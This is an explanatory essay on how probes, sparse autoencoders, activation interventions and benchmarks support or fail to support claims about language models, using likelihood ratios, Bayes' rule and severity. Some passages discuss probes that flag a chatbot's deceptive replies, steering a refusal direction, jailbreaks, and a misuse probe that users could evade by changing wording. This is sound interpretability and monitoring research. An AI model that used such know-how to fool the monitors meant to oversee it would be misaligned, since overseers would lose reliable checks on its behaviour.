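# What a probe or benchmark result rules out about an AI model

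## What probes, benchmarks and other readouts measure

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model to improve these predictions. Because engineers don't write the model's knowledge in by hand, researchers have to find out what it has learned. They can score its answers on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking them. They can also measure the internal numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and any such measurement is called a readout. One of the most widely used readouts comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from those internal numbers.

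Probes and benchmarks both produce a number, which soon serves as evidence for a broader claim about the model, such as that it can reason, that it represents the grammar of a sentence, or that it knows when a statement is false. The claim's rivals are the other states of the model, the data or the test that would also have produced that number. Many of these rivals arise from the measurement itself, so it helps to understand how each instrument works before debating what its results show.

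### From text to activations and back

Take the unfinished sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of". Software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks each one up in a table that holds a long list of numbers, a vector, for every entry in the vocabulary. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, every layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, so that the vector at "of" can come to contain something about the Space Needle. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position by itself. Neither block overwrites what was there before. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set it out, each block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream:

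hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attention(hₖ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the residual stream after layer k, and h′ₖ is the total once attention has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that keeps training stable.)

An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. A model with 32 layers produces 640 residual-stream vectors for a sentence of twenty tokens, not counting the blocks' separate outputs, so a researcher who wants a single representation of the sentence has to choose. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual choices: the vector at one designated position, such as the last token, or an average over all positions. A readout from layer 12 at the last token is evidence only about that layer and position.

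After the final layer, the model multiplies the last vector by one more matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. If training went well, "Seattle" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again to pick the next one.

### Probes

To build a probe for whether a word is a noun, researchers collect sentences with a label on every word, run them through the model without altering it, and save the activations at one layer. They then fit the formula ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the numbers adjusted during fitting, and g converts the result into a prediction. This probe is linear because it takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. For a yes-or-no property, that amounts to measuring how far the activation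 lies along one direction. More elaborate probes replace W with a small neural network.

Researchers then score the probe on examples they did not use to fit it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a post on his work with Percy Liang, Hewitt (2019) defines accuracy as the percentage of correct outputs on these held-out inputs. When the property is a quantity, such as the year of an event, researchers usually report R² instead, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's summed squared error to that of always guessing the average. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average. On held-out data, R² can fall below 0.

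Strictly, a good score supports only the claim that the property is decodable, meaning that some probe can predict it from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. Hewitt lists the conditions attached to even this claim. The activations have features that predict the property, and a particular family of functions, such as linear ones, can access those features after training in a particular way on a particular dataset. The predictions also carry over to held-out examples and are better than those from a baseline representation. People who quote a probe score tend to mention the property and omit these conditions.

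A probe's result depends on the family of functions the probe is chosen from. If the activations preserve the whole sentence, a sufficiently complex probe can extract anything that could be worked out from the sentence itself. Hewitt compares this to training a network to name the objects in a camera's photographs, which doesn't show that the camera learned to recognise objects. This is one reason researchers favour linear probes, and why Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks, which use arbitrary labels to test how much a probe can learn by itself. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or, as Barez and colleagues note, the probe may be too simple to extract it.

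### Sparse autoencoder features

Before training a probe, researchers must choose what to look for and label examples of it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which requires neither step, is a separate network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers turned to SAEs because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of meaning.

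The SAE first converts an activation x into a much longer list a, with one entry per feature, and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in a and multiplies the sum by a constant λ, so every active feature increases the total and most entries end up at zero. Zhang and colleagues give 16 to 128 times the length of the activation as the typical length of a, while Barez and colleagues list factors between 2 and 16 for the residual stream.

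A sparse autoencoder (SAE) measures how strongly each feature is active on a token, but it doesn't label the features. To label one, a researcher or an automated pipeline guesses what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common, or multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Zhang and colleagues show a feature that promotes "Food" and "food", so the label "food" seems safe. A report that "the deception feature was active" also combines a measurement with someone's interpretation of many examples, but that interpretation is much harder to get right. The lack of labels is also a disadvantage for detecting concepts. Barez and colleagues report that plain probes have outperformed SAEs at this task where labelled data exist.

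### Interventions

Probes and SAEs leave the model's computation unchanged. Interventions change activations to see how the output changes, and there are three main kinds.

Patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022) on the Space Needle sentence. The experimenters added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one at a time, at a single layer and position, and recorded how much of the probability came back. For example, if the probability had fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raised it to 0.5, that activation would have recovered half of the loss. The large recoveries came from early feed-forward blocks at the words "Space Needle" and later attention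 blocks at the final token. This suggests that the model retrieves the fact at the name and then moves it to where the answer has to appear.

Ablation removes a component by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Tang and colleagues (2024) zeroed the neurons active specifically for Chinese text, and the model answered in English instead.

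In steering, researchers add a vector v to the activation h while the model runs, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. They often obtain v by averaging the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, and Barez and colleagues report that moving activations along the resulting direction strongly changes how often the model refuses. A probe's weights can also serve as v. In each case, researchers compare the model's output with and without the change, which gives evidence about cause and effect that a probe score can't. A steering vector may shift several features at once, so the comparison doesn't show that only the intended feature changed.

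### Benchmarks

A benchmark measures a model's outputs, not its activations. It has three parts. The items are the questions or tasks. The scoring rule converts each output into points, which may involve checking for an exact match with a reference answer, running the model's code against tests, or having a person or another model grade an essay. The harness is the software that runs the model on the items. It adds instructions to each question, limits the answer's length, supplies any worked examples or tools, and extracts the final answer from the model's output. The headline score is usually the average over items.

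A benchmark score depends on the harness and the scoring rule as well as the model. If the reference answer is "Seattle" and the model outputs "It's in Seattle, Washington", a strict matching rule gives zero and a lenient one gives full marks. On multiple-choice tests, a harness can let the model write out its answer or compare the probabilities of the letters A to D, and the two methods may give different results. A model can also get the right number by either recall or calculation, and Barez and colleagues point out that success on a finite test set doesn't establish which mechanism produced the answers.

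### Error rates and AUROC

Probes used as detectors need finer measures than accuracy. A probe for false statements scores each statement, and someone chooses the threshold above which a statement is flagged. The true-positive rate is the share of false statements flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of true statements flagged. If a probe flags 95 of 100 false statements and 5 of 100 true ones, its true-positive rate is 95%, its false-positive rate is 5%, and its accuracy is 95%. On a test set of 190 true statements and 10 false ones, a probe that never flags anything also has an accuracy of 95%, but its true-positive rate is zero.

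Lowering the threshold flags more false statements, but also more true ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes this trade-off in a single number. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen false statement scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. For example, if three false statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the false statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on how the statements are ranked, it does not show how many false alarms a user will get at a particular threshold.

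### One probe, four conclusions

A linear probe might be trained on statements about landmarks, half true ("The Space Needle is in Seattle") and half false ("The Space Needle is in Rome"), and then correctly label 95% of 1,000 held-out statements with the same split. Published truth probes follow much the same pattern. People draw at least four conclusions from a result like this: the information is present in the model, the model uses it, the model believes it, and the probe will detect lies.

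The claim that the information is in the activations comes closest to what anyone measured, but "the information" is ambiguous. The activations contain something that correlates with the labels on these statements. It could be truth or familiarity, since "Space Needle" appears with "Seattle" far more often than with "Rome" in ordinary text.

A probe doesn't show whether the model's later layers use the information it decodes. Barez and colleagues observe that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and a probe will decode this as readily as anything else. They count "the model uses P" among the conclusions that probing alone does not support. To test for use, an experimenter would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers about landmarks also change.

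A model can carry and use information about a sentence without believing the sentence. It has to predict what all sorts of writers would put next, including writers who are wrong. To do that, it could well carry a signal for "most people would accept this sentence" and use that signal in producing its output. The signal would then be information about other people's opinions.

The probe's training data contained no lies. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false, but the probe learned from false sentences with no speaker trying to deceive anyone. It would therefore flag honest mistakes and miss true statements that mislead. Even if its error rates were the same on real lies, most of its flags would be wrong where lies are rare. If ten of 10,000 statements were lies, a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 500 false alarms, compared with nine or ten correct ones.

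These conclusions can't be ranked from weakest to strongest with lie detection at the top. A lie detector needs only a signal that reliably accompanies lying, and it could work well on information the model never uses. That is why Barez and colleagues defend probes for monitoring but reject them as evidence about mechanism. Each conclusion can be wrong in its own way and has its own competing explanations.

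A result rules out a rival explanation only if the result would be unlikely were that explanation true. Even a very high score doesn't rule out an explanation that would lead us to expect it.

Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. For the landmark probe, the comparison is useful even without calculating the ratio. Pure guessing on 1,000 balanced statements would almost never score more than five points from 50%, so a score of 95% rules it out. But suppose the model computes the truth of each statement at layer 12 and no later layer uses it. That rival predicts a score of 95% just as well as the claim that the model uses the information, so testing another ten thousand statements about landmarks would not separate the two.

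## State the claim and list the rival explanations

A likelihood ratio compares two statements, and both must be specific enough to predict a result. Many claims about models are too vague for that. For example, "the model represents refusal" is a typical conclusion after a probe has predicted which requests a chatbot will refuse. It doesn't specify the layer, the kind of request or any score that would count against it, so a researcher could defend it whether the probe was right 95% of the time or 65%.

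To make a claim that could be false, the researcher has to specify the model, the inputs, the quantity measured and the comparison. For example, the researcher might claim that in a particular 8-billion-parameter chat model, a linear probe on the layer-12 activation at the last token of an English request predicts whether the model will refuse, with an AUROC at least 0.05 higher than that of a classifier given only the words of the request. If the probe reached 0.93 and the word classifier 0.92, the claim would be false despite the probe's high score.

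This is a much smaller claim than the original. The researcher may have meant that the model relies on this information when it refuses. That claim needs its own sentence, such as "Removing the probe's direction from the activations lowers the refusal rate on harmful requests by at least 30 percentage points more than removing a random direction does."

### Estimands and the three rungs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state claims about a model's internals in the vocabulary of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if it could be computed exactly, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. For the first refusal claim, the estimand is the difference in AUROC across all requests of the specified kind, and the estimator is the difference on the requests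 the researcher tested. Testing more requests brings the estimate closer to the estimand, but it doesn't help if the claim is about some other quantity. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat this mismatch as a separate failure from noisy estimates. Their example is a researcher who presents the fact that a concept is linearly decodable as evidence that the network computes it.

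Joshi and colleagues sort estimands using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. They use refusal as the example.

The lowest rung is association. A researcher runs the model on many prompts, marks each one y = 1 if the model refused and y = 0 if it complied, and asks whether the activation h helps to predict y:

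p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe can predict refusal from layer-12 activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the model represents refusal there, or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode that a request mentions weapons, and this signal could reach both the layer-12 activations and, by a separate route, the components that produce the refusal.

On the second rung, intervention, the researcher replaces the activation with a chosen value h̃ and compares

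p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

The "do" marks a value that the experimenter set rather than one that arose in an ordinary run. If refusals become more common, changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not show that this activation is the only refusal mechanism, since changes elsewhere might have the same effect. It also does not show that the edit would still work against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

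The third rung, the counterfactual, concerns a single case. Suppose a jailbreak x₀ worked and the model gave harmful instructions. The counterfactual question is whether a different activation would have made the model refuse that prompt. A positive answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the model works. In Pearl's procedure, the researcher first infers from the recorded run everything besides the activation that determined the output, then changes the activation, then recomputes the output with the rest held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that standard patching does only the second step.

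This is the least settled part of their scheme. An experimenter can rerun a language model on the same prompt, with the same weights and random seed, and change one activation, whereas a patient can't go back and not take the drug. The rerun looks very much like the counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching an activation this way gives the true counterfactual. Their worry is stronger for claims about concepts, such as "had the model classified this request as harmful, it would have refused". Someone has to decide which of the model's internal values would have been different in that case, because rerunning the model doesn't determine them.

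Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often published wording is stronger than the evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung that the wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% used wording from a higher rung. When they allowed for phrases that may be mere convention, such as "the circuit", the share fell to 47%. These figures are uncertain because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations with human oversight, and the share ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models classified the same claims from a fixed prompt. Agreement is hard because the same word can be placed on different rungs. The annotators' instructions put "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the first. They add that the study is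 about wording and is not evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

### Hypotheses that the evidence cannot separate

Even a claim on the right rung can go further than its evidence. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that we cannot tell apart using the available ways of interacting with a model. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Holding a magnet near them will show which is which, but looking at them, weighing them and picking them up never will, however often we repeat it.

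As with the landmark probe, a model whose later layers use the decoded information can give the same probe scores as one whose later layers ignore it, so probing alone puts the two in the same class. An estimand is identifiable if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and a different value for each class. Measuring it then identifies the class, but not the hypothesis within it. Probing can therefore identify whether the information is decodable, which is the same for both models, but not whether the model uses it, which differs between them. An intervention on the activations could distinguish the two models.

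Interventions also leave ambiguities. If patching a group of components changes the output, that group is enough to produce the change, but other groups may be too. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination and distinguish it from underspecification, where many predictive explanations fit the same data equally well. Underspecification mainly affects probes and SAEs, and researchers can reduce it by restricting the explanations they consider, for example by allowing only simple probes. To reduce overdetermination, they need more evidence from the model, usually from more targeted interventions.

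### From a test score to a conclusion

Educational testers have a similar problem, because a pupil's score on a reading test supports some conclusions about the pupil and not others. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treated validity as a property of the conclusion that someone draws from the scores, and not of the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply his approach to machine learning and write such an argument as

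M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions and I for the inference. Researchers first write down the inference they want to draw, then list the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They may have to repeat these steps several times.

Freiesleben and Zezulka try this on ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. A natural inference is that a model's error rate on ImageNet is close to its error rate at classifying images in general. That inference needs at least three sets of conditions. The test images must be independent of the models and come from one population, and there must be enough of them. Scores must hold up on other datasets and be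 related to scores under other metrics. And the task, the images and the scoring rule must capture what people mean by classifying images.

Some of these conditions fail. When Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on it, though their ranking stayed the same. About a fifth of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, but only one counts as correct. Models also get five guesses per image, so "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counts as correct for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore drop the claim about error rates but keep the claim that models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other image-classification benchmarks too.

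The list of conditions is also a good source of rival explanations, because the failure of any condition could explain the result. For instance, if the test images were not independent of the model, the model may have scored well by memorising them.

### A working list of rivals

The table lists the most common rival explanations. In the benchmark rows, "construct" means the general ability a benchmark's designers want to measure, such as reasoning.

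| Result | Rival | What would be happening |
|---|---|---|
| A readout finds a property | Chance | The score is a fluke of a small sample, or the best of many layers and settings that the researcher tried |
| | The probe's own learning | The probe learned the task from its labels and would do about as well on an untrained network |
| | Cues in the input | Refused requests contain words like "bomb", and the activations still carry those words |
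| | Present but unused | The activations contain the information, but no later computation draws on it |
| | Redundant pathways | Several components can each produce the behaviour, and the researcher found one of them |
| | A correlated concept | The readout tracks something that accompanies refusal in the data, such as harmfulness |
| A model scores well on a benchmark | Memorised items | The questions or their answers were in the training data |
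| | Shortcuts | A superficial pattern gives the answer away, such as the right option usually being the longest |
| | Faulty scoring | The answer key has errors, or the rule gives credit for wrong answers |
| | The harness | The prompt, the tools or the number of attempts explains the score |
| | Narrow skill | The model handles items of this type but not the rest of the construct |
| A test finds nothing, or a score is low | A weak test | The sample was too small, the probe too simple or the layer the wrong one |
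| | Poor elicitation | The prompt, tools, training or budget did not draw out what the model can do |

Chance and the probe's own learning belong on the list of rival explanations, even if they seem obvious. Méloux and colleagues took their title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues did something similar with BERT, an early language model. They gave it random weights, so that it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several measures of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a simple probe scored better than one would expect from an untrained network. They deliberately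 did not correct for the number of correlations they tried, and they expect that doing so would remove most of the significant ones. They think the harder cases are results that are well above chance but no better than those from a random network.

Which rival explanations matter depends on the claim. If the claim is only that refusal can be decoded from a layer, it holds even if the probe relies on words like "bomb". But that reliance is a serious rival explanation if the claim is that the model has worked out that a request is harmful. When a model has redundant pathways, a researcher who finds one may call it the mechanism and miss the others. A researcher who removes a component and sees no change may also wrongly conclude that it had no role, when another component compensated for its removal.

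A correlated concept is often the hardest rival explanation to notice, because the researcher chose the examples. Suppose the honest statements in a dataset are also the formal ones. A feature that separates them from the rest could track honesty or formality. To tell which, the researcher would need honest statements in slang and lies in formal prose. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label describes a feature together with the examples used to find it, not the feature alone.

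A low score can also have several explanations, as Freiesleben and Zezulka show with the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. Research teams submitted 160 models, using data from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. The best R² was 0.23 for household material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. These scores could mean that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, but the data may also have been inadequate. The survey had 12,942 variables, about three for every family, which left little data for learning which of them mattered. Interviews with 40 of the families also revealed influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family. The results still support the narrower claim that predictions made from the data usually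 available are likely to be poor.

### When a claim is too vague to have rivals

The claim "the model has some grasp of what it should refuse" is too vague for anyone to list rival explanations. A high probe score fits the claim, and so does a low one, since the grasp might be in another layer or take a form that the probe can't detect. In Kane's approach, an interpretation that is not well defined is not valid, and neither is one that rests on doubtful assumptions.

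One way to check a claim is to ask the person making it what result would persuade them to withdraw it. If they can't think of one, the claim needs rewriting. The problem is usually a verb such as "knows", "understands" or "encodes", and it helps to replace the verb with a description of what was measured.

The checklist from Joshi and colleagues goes further, asking for the quantity measured, the rungs of the method and of the claim, the alternatives not yet ruled out, the variations tried and the limits of the result. For the refusal probe, a researcher might enter the difference in AUROC from the word classifier as the quantity, association for both rungs, "may track harmfulness instead of refusal" as the remaining alternative, three prompt templates and five random seeds as the variations, and "English requests to this model, excluding jailbreaks" as the limits. A claim can be narrowed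 so far that it no longer bears on anything a reader cares about, but Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a more general inference needs more conditions and more evidence.

### Judging an interpretation by its use

Some researchers think much of this effort is misplaced. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for an eventual goal and give immediate feedback. A steering vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests, or a probe that detects misuse, has practical value whether or not anyone has found the model's true variables. Internal measures such as an SAE's reconstruction error are a poor substitute, because an SAE can score well on them without having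 found anything meaningful.

Joshi and colleagues accept that such methods can work, but argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also work on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They point to steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, edits to a model's knowledge that disappear when someone paraphrases the question, and SAE-based probes that fail when the data change. In *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum reader who broadly supports the pragmatic approach also warns that the harder a team optimises for a proxy task, the more likely the task is to diverge from the goal.

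The reply is convincing against anyone who treats a proxy score as a guarantee, but weaker against a team that keeps testing its method on new kinds of data. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive testing of this sort partly answers their concern, and say they still have to show that their own framework can predict failures. In their study of wording, applied papers had the lowest rate of overstated claims, an average of 35% per paper, compared with 64% for papers on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task. There were only seven applied papers, but the difference makes sense, since a claim that a probe caught a certain share of misuse already includes the quantity measured.

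A claim that a probe is useful has fewer rival explanations than a claim about what the model represents, but it still has some. A company that deploys a misuse probe can leave open whether the model represents misuse, but it needs to know whether the probe responds to misuse or to the swear words that accompanied it in the test data. If the probe responds to swearing, users could evade it by not swearing.

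## Weigh the result against each rival

The company with the misuse probe could test it on polite requests for help with fraud and on harmless requests full of swearing. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the outcome favours one explanation of the probe's success over the other. Bayes' rule combines that ratio with what people had reason to believe before the test.

### Bayes' rule and the law of likelihood

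The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are one probability divided by another. If a claim is four times as probable as its rival, the odds are 4 to 1. For a claim C, a rival R and a result E,

P(C | E) / P(R | E) = [P(C) / P(R)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | R)]

where the vertical bar means "given". The first bracket holds the prior odds, from before anyone saw the result, and the second holds the likelihood ratio. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds.

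The formula comes from writing Bayes' rule for the claim, P(C | E) = P(E | C) P(C) / P(E), doing the same for the rival, and dividing the first by the second. P(E) cancels, which is convenient because it is the probability of the result averaged over every possible explanation, including those nobody has thought of.

People with different prior odds will reach different posterior odds, but they can still agree on the likelihood ratio. In 1965 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed treating this ratio as the measure of evidence. Under his law of likelihood, a result is better evidence for one hypothesis than for another if it is more probable under the first. The statistician Richard Royall became a leading defender of the law. As Mayo (2018) recounts in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, Royall separated three questions: what to believe after seeing a result, what to do, and how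 to interpret the result as evidence for one hypothesis against another. The likelihood ratio answers only the third.

Royall gives the example of a medical treatment that succeeds with 9 of 17 patients. The old treatment worked about 20% of the time, and the researchers hoped the new one would work 80% of the time. The result favours 80% over 20% by a ratio of 4. But it favours 50% over 80% by a ratio of 22, so anyone who compared only 80% and 20% would be choosing between two poor explanations. Under the law of likelihood, a result can support a hypothesis only relative to another. The philosopher Elliott Sober takes the same view, and faults significance tests for rejecting a hypothesis without comparing it with an alternative.

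### A benchmark score of 90%

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 four-option questions right, and someone claims that it can solve about 90% of such problems, including new ones. A model that guessed would get about 25 right. Its chance of getting exactly 90 is less than one in 10⁴², whereas a model with the claimed ability would get exactly 90 about 13% of the time. The ratio between these probabilities is so large that no reasonable prior odds would make guessing the more likely explanation.

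Another rival explanation is that the questions were in the training data, and the model memorised the answers to five in six of them but can solve only 40% of unfamiliar ones. In that case the model would also score about 90. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the score barely changes the odds, which still depend on how often benchmark questions leak into training data.

A modest ratio like 7 may reflect how precisely someone chose to word each hypothesis. Memorisation could have produced a score of 60 or 97 as easily as 90. If its probability is spread evenly over every score from 50 to 100, it gives 90 a probability of only 2%, and the claim that the model can solve such problems is favoured by a ratio of nearly 7. But that claim doesn't predict 90 in particular either, and if it is equally vague, the ratio goes back to 1.

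Newly written questions would separate the two hypotheses much better. Suppose the experimenters write 100 of them, matched to the old ones in topic, format and difficulty, and the model again gets 90 right. The memorisation hypothesis predicts about 40, so the likelihood ratio against it is now roughly 10²⁴.

A milder version of memorisation is harder to exclude. Suppose the model had memorised 60% of the old questions and can solve 75% of unfamiliar ones, which again comes to 90% on the old set. If it gets 90 of the 100 new questions right, that result is about 1,400 times as likely under the original claim as under this rival. If it gets 84 right, the result is only about twice as likely. That score is more than enough to reject an ability of 40%, but it barely distinguishes 90% from 75%.

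The new questions also don't rule out some rival explanations. If the right option is usually the longest in the old set, and the writers matched that format closely, a model that picks the longest option will do equally well on both sets.

### A probe that flags deceptive replies

A likelihood ratio can also be large and still leave the claim improbable. Suppose a probe flags 95% of a chatbot's deceptive replies and 1% of its honest ones, so that a flag is 95 times as likely if the reply is deceptive. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the posterior odds are

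(1/999) × 95 ≈ 0.095

In 100,000 replies, the probe would flag 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so a flagged reply has about a 9% probability of being deceptive. As with the landmark probe, most flags are wrong because the probe's target is rare.

The flag is strong evidence of deception, since it raised the probability from 0.1% to almost 9%. The result is still low because the starting probability was so low. Many people would expect an answer nearer 95%, because it's easy to confuse the probability of a flag given deception with the probability of deception given a flag. If half the replies in a test set were deceptive, 99% of the same probe's flags would be correct, so the share of correct flags on a balanced test set is a poor guide to what users will see.

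A reply that the probe doesn't flag has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being deceptive, so the probe might be more useful for deciding which replies to leave alone than for accusing the model. A second detector could help with flagged replies. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first probe's, two flags would give a combined ratio of 95 × 95, or 9,025, and raise the probability of deception to 90%. But a second probe trained on the same examples, one layer further up, would probably make many of the same mistakes, so a flag from it would add much less evidence. These figures all assume that the error rates are known, but those rates are difficult to measure on real deception.

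### Results found by searching

In both examples someone had stated the hypotheses before seeing the result. Interpretability researchers often find their hypotheses by searching. Suppose a researcher searches an SAE's 65,536 features for one that is active on all eight of a set of deceptive prompts and on none of eight honest ones. Suppose also that no feature has anything to do with deception, and that whether each feature is active on each prompt is an independent coin toss. Any particular feature has a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching all sixteen labels, but the chance that at least one feature matches is 63%.

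The researcher finds one match, feature 31,207. The likelihood ratio favours the hypothesis that this feature tracks deception over the coin-toss hypothesis by 65,536 to 1. Royall accepted conclusions of this kind. In his example, someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. The likelihood ratio favours a pack of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal pack by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured a pack made up entirely of that card by the same ratio.

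Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sees this as a reason to reject the law. She holds that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed any flaw in it. A test's severity depends on the whole procedure, including the results it could have produced but didn't. Whatever card is drawn favours some trick pack, so the trick-pack hypothesis has not passed any test. The feature search would have turned up a "deception feature" 63% of the time even if none existed.

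Mayo makes the same complaint about experimenters who keep collecting data until they get the result they want. When there is no effect, a significance test at the 5% level should give a false alarm one time in twenty. If the experimenter repeats the test after every observation and stops at the first significant result, Mayo gives the chance of a false alarm as 19% by the tenth observation, 37.5% by the hundredth and 53% by the thousandth. The chance approaches 100% as the number of observations grows.

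Defenders of the likelihood view can reasonably reply that an experimenter's private plans shouldn't change what the same data show about the world. Two experimenters might have identical sets of 169 observations, though one planned to collect 169 and the other stopped there because the result had just become significant. The stopping rule multiplies the probability of the data by the same constant under every hypothesis, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Royall answered the trick-pack objection by noting that such packs are rare to begin with, so a ratio of 52 still leaves them improbable. The statistician Leonard Savage also showed that if two exact hypotheses are fixed in advance, the chance of getting a ratio above r in favour of the false one is less than 1/r, though that guarantee weakens as more hypotheses enter the comparison.

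Mayo doesn't think low prior probabilities can do this. Suppose one researcher names feature 31,207 in advance and another finds it by searching. Their hypotheses are the same and have the same prior probability, but the first researcher has tested hers much better. Mayo also points out that people find after-the-fact explanations very convincing, so their sense of what is plausible gives them little protection.

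The feature search suggests that the two sides are closer in practice than this exchange implies. The ratio of 65,536 belongs to a hypothesis about feature 31,207 that nobody had in mind beforehand. The researcher wanted to know whether the SAE has a deception feature. The probability of finding exactly one match is about 37% if it has none, and also about 37% if it has one that is equally likely to be any of the 65,536, so the ratio for that question is 1. Royall would not have allowed this comparison, because "some feature tracks deception" combines thousands of separate hypotheses. A Bayesian can make it by spreading the prior probability across them, and then reaches much the same verdict as Mayo.

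But the Bayesian can do so only after learning about the search. A reader who sees a paper about feature 31,207 and its sixteen correct labels can't tell that the other 65,535 features were candidates too. This seems the best practical argument for Mayo's position, since she requires researchers to report the search as part of their evidence. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) raises a similar worry, that the features shown in prominent demonstrations of SAEs may not be representative of the rest. Statisticians have corrections for such multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy is to test feature 31,207 on sixteen new prompts, where it would again have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching every label by luck.

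Severity also helps in designing a test against one particular rival. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a way to check whether an algorithm predicts what its makers intended or something correlated with it. An admissions algorithm, for example, might be meant to predict which applicants will do well but predict their gender instead. The test compares the algorithm's error in predicting an acceptable outcome, such as grades, with its error in predicting the unwanted one, after adjusting the predictions to each outcome. An algorithm that predicts the unwanted outcome at least as well is unlikely to pass. In the paper's admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Not passing is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. The same kind of test could check whether a refusal probe predicts refusal better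 than it predicts whether the request is harmful.

### Reading a concept off an active feature

Suppose a feature labelled "deception" becomes active, and a researcher concludes that the model is deceiving someone. Neuroscientists have drawn this kind of conclusion from brain scans, a practice they call reverse inference. In one study, the striatum, which other work had linked to reward, was more active when rats suckled pups than when rats received cocaine. The experimenters concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine.

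In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack pointed out that activity in a brain region doesn't prove that someone is using a particular mental process, even if other studies have found the region active during that process. Other processes may activate it too. To measure how weak this inference was for Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language, he used the BrainMap database, which then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He counted how many reported activity within a 20-millimetre cube in this region.

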